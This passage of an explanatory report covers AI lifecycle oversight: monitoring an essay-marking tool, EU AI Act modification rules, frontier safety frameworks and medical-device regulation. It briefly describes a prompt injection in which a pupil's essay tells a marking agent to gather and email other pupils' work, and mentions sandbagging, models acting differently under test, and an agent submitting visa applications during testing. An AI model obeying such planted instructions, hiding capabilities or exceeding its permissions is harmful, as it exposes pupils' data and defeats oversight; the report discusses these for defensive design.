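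Neither the index nor the test shows that the marks have become less accurate. Pupils may have written less because the question was narrower, and the tool may mark short essays well. The scanner may also be losing last pages again. The board should count pages before anyone retrains the model, because retraining on cut-off essays would teach it to treat them as complete.

A low index doesn't prove that the tool is safe either. Pupils could write essays of the usual length but fill them with phrases that fool the tool. The index also depends on the choice of bands. With a single band it is always zero, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that it becomes infinite if a band is empty in only one of the samples. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when some categories are small, because it stays finite. If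 the company tests twenty features at the 5 per cent level, it should expect about one false alarm each time, so it needs to correct for multiple tests.

### Re-marking a random sample

To find out whether the marks are still right, the board needs people to mark essays again. Suppose two examiners who can't see the tool's marks re-mark 400 essays chosen at random, and the board raises an alarm if the tool made 10 or more serious errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of an alarm is

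Σ C(400, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summing from *i* = 10 to *i* = 400

If the true rate is still 1.2 per cent, the board should expect about 5 serious errors, and the check will give a false alarm about 2.4 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 3 per cent, the check will detect the rise about 76 per cent of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore only moderate evidence that the rate has not risen.

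The board could raise the alarm at 8 errors instead. It would then catch a rise to 3 per cent about 91 per cent of the time, but the false alarm rate would more than quadruple, to about 11 per cent. Or it could keep the limit at 10 and check a second batch of 400. At least one of the two checks would catch the rise about 94 per cent of the time, and at least one would give a false alarm in about 5 per cent of cases. Each batch takes about 133 hours of examiners' time, at ten minutes per essay for each examiner. Because an alarm may be false, the board should first pause the release of marks and check a larger sample.

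A random sample of all essays gives little protection to small groups. Only about 40 of the 400 sampled essays would be by pupils learning English. If serious errors rose to 6 per cent in that group and stayed at 1.2 per cent elsewhere, the alarm would sound only about one time in seven, although 600 of the group's 10,000 pupils would have badly wrong marks. The board needs a separate sample for each group it wants to monitor.

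### When correct answers arrive late or never

Suppose the tool marks 5,000 essays a day and re-marking the first sample takes ten days. By the time the board learns that the error rate is 3 per cent, the tool has marked 50,000 essays and made about 1,500 serious errors. The board can still correct them if it has held back the results, but once colleges have filled their places, a corrected mark may come too late to help.

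Some outcomes are never observed. If the tool wrongly fails a capable pupil and a college turns that pupil away, nobody finds out how well the pupil would have done there. The college sees results only for the pupils it admitted, and even good results from them don't show whether it wrongly turned others away.

Organisations often rely on substitutes for the correct answer, and these can mislead. The average mark, for example, stays the same if 500 pupils are marked 5 points too high and another 500 are marked 5 points too low. Examiners' corrections are no more reliable because, as in the supervised trial, they also become rarer when examiners stop reading. The independent sample has to continue for as long as the tool is in use, even though it is an obvious cost to cut after two years without problems.

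### Incidents, complaints and appeals

Under ISO/IEC 5338, organisations should report and assess every incident, including system failures and data errors. If an examiner notices that the system gave a strong satirical essay a mark of 7, they should report it even though no pupil was harmed, because the next examiner might miss a similar error. The report should give the system version, the essay, the time and the number of other essays that the same fault might have affected.

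Rao and colleagues found confusion about where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and workshop participants thought monitoring depended too much on news coverage. The board and the company should so agree on their own definition of an incident, with examples, and on one address for reports. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within set deadlines, so the company should also record when it first learned of each incident.

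An appeal is a request for the board to reconsider one pupil's mark, while a complaint may concern the whole process. The examiner who hears an appeal should read the essay without seeing the tool's mark, so that it doesn't influence their judgment. The board should also look for patterns across appeals. If eight appeals from one school succeed, its scanner might be faulty, and the board should check the school's other essays without waiting for more pupils to appeal.

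Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 pupils appeal and the board finds 240 serious errors. That is 12 per cent of appeals and 0.24 per cent of all essays, but if another 960 serious errors went unappealed, the true rate would be 1.2 per cent.

### Rollback and fresh tests

The quickest repair is often to roll back to an earlier version that worked better. Rollback helps only if the company has kept both that version and the software that prepares its inputs, and has practised the switch. Even then, the earlier version may be unsuitable, for example if it was trained on an old marking scheme.

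Rollback doesn't correct the marks already given. If a faulty update ran for three days and marked 15,000 essays, with serious errors in 3 per cent of them, about 450 pupils have badly wrong marks. The board must use the logs to find the essays the update marked and have them re-marked.

Any change that could alter a mark needs new tests, but how much testing depends on the change. After a scanner repair, the company can test the scanner and run a set of old essays through the whole tool to check that nothing else has changed. Retraining the model can change any mark, so it requires the full release tests on unseen essays from every group. A new screen for examiners doesn't change the model but may affect how often they accept its mistakes, so the board should repeat the test with planted errors.

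### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system must carry out a new conformity assessment as the system's provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules allows a provider to reuse tests and documents for aspects that the change did not affect.

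CERRE's borderline examples come from a tool that ranks job applicants, but they have close counterparts in essay marking:

| Change to the essay tool | Is it probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains it each year on new essays of the same kind | No, if the company planned this in the first assessment and the results stay within the limits it set there |
| The board lowers the level of confidence at which an essay goes to an examiner | Unclear, because the risk to pupils may rise although the model and code are the same |
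| The board extends it from one examination to all its English examinations | Unclear, because the purpose is similar but many more pupils are affected |
| The board starts using it to decide which pupils may enter an advanced course | Yes, unless the first assessment covered this use |

The same question arises when a supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside a tool. CERRE wrote its paper in June 2026 partly to inform Commission guidelines that were still in preparation, so these answers are provisional. The paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold.

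The wording about planned changes gives providers a reason to think ahead. The company could describe annual retraining in its first assessment, including the kind of essays it will use, the tests it will repeat and the limit for each group. Regulators of medical AI already approve some changes in advance in a similar way. A plan that permitted "improvements to the model" would be too vague for anyone to check whether a change stayed within it.

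Changing one system can also cause harm in another that nobody changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set alarms on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may work less well because their makers validated them with the old scores. A college that automatically admits pupils above a certain mark could have the same problem after an update to the essay tool. The company should keep a list of the systems that use its marks and warn their owners before each change.

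### NIST's argument for continuous updating

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems' security. The proof concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

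The main theorem assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes another one. Vassilev takes a large number *n* and considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

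Suppose a checker could verify a proof of that statement for some *x*. A program could search through every prompt and proof until it found one that the checker accepted, and output *x*. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so for a large enough *n*, a program shorter than *n* would output *x*, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify any true statement of this kind. A second theorem extends the argument to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

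NIST and Vassilev's conclusion that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails is stronger than their argument supports. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, but it would be useless. If prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of the forbidden ones also exists in principle, although it would be far too long for anyone to compile. The proof doesn't cover drift or ordinary marking errors.

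The practical advice has better support from experience. Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding an attack take more effort than it is worth. For the essay tool, this means inviting teachers to try new tricks before every examination, since a trick that one pupil discovers this summer could be widely known by next summer.

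### Retiring the tool

The board might retire the tool because its error rate has risen, a new syllabus makes it unsuitable, or checking it costs more than it saves. The board should first make sure it has enough examiners for the next examination. It should then tell the colleges and schools whose systems read the tool's marks, and check that those systems will work with whatever replaces it, because a program that is set up to receive a mark every night may treat a missing one as zero.

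The company and the board must also dispose of the essays. Copies may exist in backups, in test sets and with the contractors who labelled them. The model may also have memorised passages, so keeping it may preserve parts of the essays even after every copy is deleted.

The company must keep some records after it retires the system. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. The board also needs the logs and essays from the last examination until the appeal period ends. For each type of record, the retirement plan should state who keeps it, how long they keep it and who confirms its deletion.

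Pupils will keep using the tool's marks to apply for courses and jobs long after it is retired. If somebody discovers a fault two years later, the board must work out whose marks it affected and correct them. The board should name a person to handle such cases, and its contract should guarantee access to the records even if the company closes.

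## Building on general-purpose models and agents

Suppose the essay company stops training its own model and builds the next version of its tool on a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that many firms build into their products. The company rents access to a large language model, sends it each essay with the marking scheme and a written instruction (the prompt), and gets back a mark. This could save years of work, but it weakens several assumptions behind the earlier stages of the lifecycle.

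### Assumptions that weaken

A lifecycle framework starts from a stated purpose. The supplier of a general-purpose model can't state one in useful detail, because its customers use the same model to write software, summarise contracts and mark essays. The supplier has no particular reason to check how the model treats a satirical dialogue by a 16-year-old. The company building on the model sets the purpose through its prompt and software, so the hazard analysis and the requirements are still that company's job. An engineer can change the purpose in a minute by editing the prompt, so a new prompt needs the same approval as a new model.

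The company can no longer inspect the training data, so it can't check how much dialect writing they contain or whether they include essays that the board has published, which would inflate the tool's test scores. It therefore has to use tests on unpublished essays to make up for the evidence it would otherwise have taken from its own data records.

The supplier also decides when the model changes. Batzolis and colleagues make updates a separate stage in their lifecycle for language models, because updates can arrive automatically, often without review, through a channel the customer already trusts. Access can also end suddenly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026)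 reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. If the model used by the board's supplier became unavailable in results week, the board would need its examiners back immediately.

Agents also weaken the assumption that a person reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. An examiner can correct a wrong mark before it counts, but an agent's mistake may take effect immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. Tests of agents can cause harm, as happened in July 2026, so the test environment needs limits as strict as those on the finished product.

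An agent can combine permitted actions into something nobody authorised, so checking permissions one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the essay agent is allowed to open any essay in the database and email schools. A pupil could write an instruction into an essay telling the agent to collect other pupils' work and send it to an outside address, and the agent could do this with the permissions it already has.

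### How the duties divide

| Party | In the example | Main duties under the EU's AI Act | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The firm that trains the language model and rents it out | Document the model, inform the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | How each customer uses the model |
| System provider | The essay company | Meet the high-risk duties for the whole tool, including the rented part | The training data and most of the supplier's test results |
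| Deployer | The examination board | Follow the instructions, assign oversight, monitor the tool and keep its logs | Most of the choices made by the other two |

The model provider's duties in the table come from Article 53. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. These providers must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to write technical documentation or inform the firms that build on their models. A company that downloads such a model may therefore get less information than a company that rents one.

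Providers of systemic-risk models can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice. The code requires them always to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these is about marking, so a provider could meet all its duties and still give the essay company no evidence that the model marks second-language pupils accurately.

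Batzolis and colleagues identify three handoffs of responsibility: from the data team to the model team, then to the model's distributor, and finally to the deployer. The deployer then becomes accountable for a system whose basic design it had no part in and typically can't inspect. But Batzolis and colleagues go too far in listing human oversight and logging under Articles 14 and 12 as the deployer's responsibilities. Those articles require the provider to build a system that people can oversee and that records events. The deployer's duty to use these features is in Article 26. For example, if the board's examiners can't oversee the system because the essay company's screen hides the essay, the company is at fault.

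Outside the EU, the division is often less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the ownership of AI systems as ill-specified, which leaves open whether the developer or the buyer should be responsible for them. Contracts have to settle much of this. In the EU, once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25 will require the essay company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply.

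### Safety frameworks as lifecycle processes

The companies that train the most capable models have a lifecycle process of their own. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from such models, and twelve companies published one after a government summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. The details differ, but the work generally runs like this:

1. **Identify the harms.** OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. One of Anthropic's two frameworks starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.
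2. **Set capability thresholds.** A threshold is a level of ability at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. One of Meta's is the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.
3. **Test the model.** Testers look for the most it can do, including with extra tools or training. Microsoft commits to repeating its tests at least every six months, because better tools can make an unchanged model more capable.
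4. **Match the safeguards to the result.** These include security against theft and filters against misuse. If a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, for example, a framework might require filters that stop 999 of every 1,000 such requests.
5. **Decide.** At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. If the safeguards fall short, a framework should commit the company to pausing development or release.

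The reasoning resembles that behind the essay tool's 2 per cent limit. But a random sample of ordinary use can't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model could do for a determined attacker, or on its own. The main decision may also need to come before release, because a company's own staff use new models first. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after some period of broad internal use.

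The last step also depends on who can refuse a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's board could still reverse an override, but only if it learned of the disagreement.

### How the frameworks scored

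In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company sets a maximum acceptable risk in each area, for example as a number of deaths. Scores run from 0 per cent, for a framework that omits the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A company that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that promises it.

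| Dimension | What it covers | Highest score | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and continued monitoring | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
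| Risk governance | Decisions, audit, oversight and openness | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | | **Anthropic, 34%** | **18%** | **54%** |

OpenAI came second overall with 33 per cent, followed by G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere was last with 8. The final column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. That score is triple the median, but still leaves almost half of the benchmark unmet.

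Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. This is like the examination board naming the person who approves the essay tool without setting the 2 per cent limit. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

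Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a vague framework. Practice can differ from promises, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also gave credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, so that ranking warrants some caution. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced with a new version in February 2026.

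The wording of these documents now has legal weight. Signatories of the EU code must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This should make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because vague wording such as "may consider" is hard to violate.

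Later grades are not much more encouraging. For the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June and graded nine companies from A to F. The index's section on safety frameworks is organised around the same four dimensions as SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Of the four companies without a framework of their own, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. These letters can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages, so they don't show whether frameworks improved over the six months.

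The index reports one clear change for the worse, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all having weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A serious argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, none has to stop first, and the reviewers warn of a collective race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A firm that builds on one of these models should at least read the current version of its supplier's framework, since a safeguard it relied on last year may have become optional.

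### When the evidence has a short life

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models typically use one of three arguments: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A favourable assessment based on the first argument may be right for the current model, but its conclusion weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

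Test results can also be misleading if a model changes its behavior when tested. Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced system might conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may also behave well when a task looks like a test but differently in real work.

If a model's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 950 of 1,000 cases, the model may still have behaved as it otherwise would, but testers have only 50 cases without any sign of suspicion to compare with the rest. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 50, the upper bound on its error rate, calculated as for the essay tool, would be about 5.8 per cent, and those cases might be unusual in other ways. The essay company has an easier task when testing its tool, because it can use real essays in the format that the tool receives in June. But an agent is more likely to suspect a test if the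 company gives it an invented emergency and an implausibly convenient password.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, the government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from the leading companies. In August 2026 it completed a framework for testing whether new models can carry out cyberattacks, which developers may decline to use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House Accord followed in September with four commitments and no dates. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

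| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The controls should, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force that negotiated the dates has also told companies to report incidents.

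Outside auditors would address one of the weakest areas in the SaferAI study. But the commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not started work. Customers can make the pledge more useful by asking their supplier who the auditor is, what the audit covers and whether they can see a summary.

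### Steps for a small developer

The essay company has eight employees and cannot influence how its supplier trains models, but it can control how it uses them. Batzolis and colleagues suggest adopting their 32-stage lifecycle gradually, starting with its four layers and three handoffs. Those are about as much as a firm this size could manage. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes access control, supply chain security and change management in all four of its phases, from design to operation, so the steps below need attention for as long as the tool is in use.

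The company should first pin the model's version by requesting an exact, dated one, because a general name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next week. It should store the version, prompt and settings with every mark. The supplier may still change other parts of its service, such as safety filters, so the company can send the same 100 essays each morning during the marking season and look for changes larger than the normal variation between runs. If it downloads a model instead, it controls the version completely, but it should test the compressed copy it will run, since compression can alter a model's behaviour.

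It should then retest after each update, comparing the old and new versions on the same essays. Suppose each version makes serious errors on 12 essays in 1,000, but only 4 of those essays are the same for both versions. The error rate is unchanged, yet the new version gets 8 essays badly wrong that the old one marked acceptably. In a year with 100,000 essays, that would affect about 800 pupils. Someone should read the 8 essays to see what they have in common, because they might all be in dialect. Unlike the release tests, this comparison can use old essays.

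If the tool becomes an agent, its permissions should be as narrow as the job allows:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read an essay | Only the one it is marking, without the pupil's name |
| Read the marking scheme | Yes, but it can't edit the scheme |
| Propose a mark | Yes, and ordinary software rejects anything except a whole number from 0 to 20 |
| Change a released mark | No, an examiner does this |
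| Search the web or send email | No |

A hidden instruction could still raise the mark of the pupil who wrote it, but it couldn't reach anyone else's essay. The company should enforce these limits in the surrounding software, because the agent may not follow a prompt that asks it not to send email.

The contract should guarantee notice of changes, with the notice period based on how long retesting and approval take. Two examiners spending ten minutes each on 1,000 fresh essays need about 333 hours, or nearly ten working days for a team of five. Collecting the essays, running the tests and getting the board's approval could easily take another month. Fourteen days' notice would therefore be far too short, but ninety would leave time to spare. The company should also ask the supplier not to retire a version between May and August, and it must pass every notice on to the board.

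The contract should also forbid the supplier from training on the company's secret test essays, which the supplier receives each time the company runs a test. If the supplier trains on them, they are no longer a fair test of the next version. The ban would protect the pupils' privacy too.

A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with such a small customer. The company can then choose a supplier whose standard terms promise enough notice, or use a downloaded model that nobody can withdraw. No contract would have kept Fable 5 available after the government's order, so the company also needs a second model that has already passed the release tests, or enough examiners to work without a model. When the company leaves a supplier, it should cancel its access keys, because a forgotten key may still work for anyone who finds it.

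## Medical devices, road vehicles and aircraft

Makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft had strict safety rules long before they used machine learning. They grade a product by how badly a failure could hurt someone, keep records that let investigators trace a fault, and control changes. Much of this also applies to AI, but each sector has had to add to its rules.

### Medical software and IEC 62304

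IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, dates from 2006 and covers five main processes: development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management (keeping track of versions) and problem resolution. The manufacturer gives the software a safety class, which determines how much work the standard requires. Class A software can't cause injury, Class B could cause a minor injury and Class C could cause death or serious injury.

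To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says many manufacturers misunderstand this rule. The assumption is used only to set the class and doesn't estimate how often the software fails. The rule suits AI well. For a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, the manufacturer assumes the program misses a stroke and considers what happens next. The harm may be small if a radiologist reads every scan within minutes anyway, but the patient could wait for hours if the hospital uses the program to decide which scans to read first.

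The standard's amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), explicitly excludes validation and final release of the device, even if the device consists entirely of software. A manufacturer could therefore follow every clause of the standard and still have no evidence that the program helps patients. The standard also has no process for collecting training data. Its rules for "software of unknown provenance", meaning existing components not built for a medical device, could cover a downloaded model. But those rules rely partly on published lists of a component's known faults, and few models have such a list.

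In July 2026, Johner Institute reported that the last draft of the second edition of IEC 62304 had drawn almost 1,500 comments and that publication might slip to 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to merge Classes B and C and extend the standard to other health software. For the next few years, manufacturers will have to look elsewhere for rules on the AI parts of their software.

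### The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which doesn't have to contain AI.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guide to what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its whole life. It links the parts of a submission to four stages:

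| Stage | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Development | Risks, data management, and how it built the model |
| Validation | The test data, and performance in the intended use |
| Final device | What the device does, its screens and labels, and a public summary |
| After sale | Performance monitoring and cybersecurity |

Under the draft, manufacturers should not call model tuning "validation", which avoids the confusion described in the first section. They should also list the settings that users can change, such as the alert threshold, and say who may change them. These settings matter because a hospital that lowers the threshold will get more alerts from an unchanged model.

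The guidance has been a draft since 7 January 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put its completion on the second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal duties, although a manufacturer that ignores them should expect more questions.

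### Updates approved in advance

Medicine's most distinctive addition is the predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is slow for a model that could improve with every new batch of data. With a plan, the FDA reviews future changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without another submission.

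FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of each planned change, the method for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its likely impact. The testing method needs limits set in advance. If an update misses those limits because of a fault in the update itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.

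In an earlier edition of the guidance, the FDA illustrated the limits of such plans with invented devices:

| Device | Update | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retrain on more data to cut false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | No, because the plan included this and the manufacturer followed it |
| The same alarm | Claim that it now predicts instability before it begins | Yes, because the plan covered only detection |
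| Skin lesion software for doctors | Run on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | No |
| The same software | Sell a version that patients use themselves | Yes, because patients bring new risks |

The new claim in the alarm example fell outside the plan even though it might have been true. The retrained model had learned to predict instability, but the manufacturer had no agreed method for testing that claim. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, such as by using a different standard to decide which answers are correct.

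Another useful rule is for the manufacturer to compare each update with both the previous version and the original. Suppose an alarm originally detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but leave the alarm detecting only 82.5 per cent. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because it would lower detection to 87 per cent, a loss of 3 points. The essay company could apply the same rule when it retrains its tool each year.

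The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, but the FDA recommends discussing automatic updates with the agency first. Local versions are harder to monitor. If fifty hospitals have fifty slightly different models, a fault in one may produce too few incidents for anyone to see a pattern.

### Testing a sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic, whose patient record software is common in American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores inpatients' risk of sepsis so that staff can act early. The model's history shows why a developer's own figures aren't enough.

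*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 per cent. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

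They also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.63 at Michigan, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because the results varied this much, a hospital couldn't learn the model's accuracy from a single published figure before buying it.

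Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different kind of model and trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. That is a good result, but the study also found that staff received a great many alerts, only a small share of which were correct.

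These findings are compatible because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inpatients develop it, and a model flags 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent of the others. It will flag 400 patients with sepsis and 1,425 without it, so nearly four alerts in five will be false. A nurse who has answered several false alerts in a shift may be slower to answer the next one. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unhelpful alerts.

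Even an accurate alert helps only if it comes before the doctor has noticed the problem and leads to better treatment. A validation study that compares scores with diagnoses doesn't measure this. A trial could, by comparing patient outcomes with and without the alerts, but few manufacturers have run one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the count in its title. The lack of such trials is medicine's main gap. The 510(k) route allows it because a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one that nobody tested on outcomes either.

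### What recalls reveal

Two recent studies looked at whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

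Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had it, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled:

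| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high without a study as with one, but the gap narrowed sharply in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. The ranges around these estimates overlapped almost completely.

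Part of the narrowing is probably real. Devices that combined software with hardware were recalled more often than standalone software (12.1 against 2.1 per cent), perhaps because they have more parts that can fail. But the method may also have hidden some of the effect. By design, it pulls weak associations towards zero, and it adjusts for problems reported after sale. If devices without studies are recalled because they have more of these problems, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

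Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety because they happen only after someone notices a fault, and Lee and colleagues could not count software fixes that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so their findings are not independent. Missing clinical evidence can reasonably be seen as a warning sign, but a study would not necessarily have prevented a particular recall. A reported study may also be weak evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found details of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study.

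In Ren and colleagues' data, the most commonly reported problems concerned how people used the devices, and affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Testing a model on stored scans can't reveal such problems.

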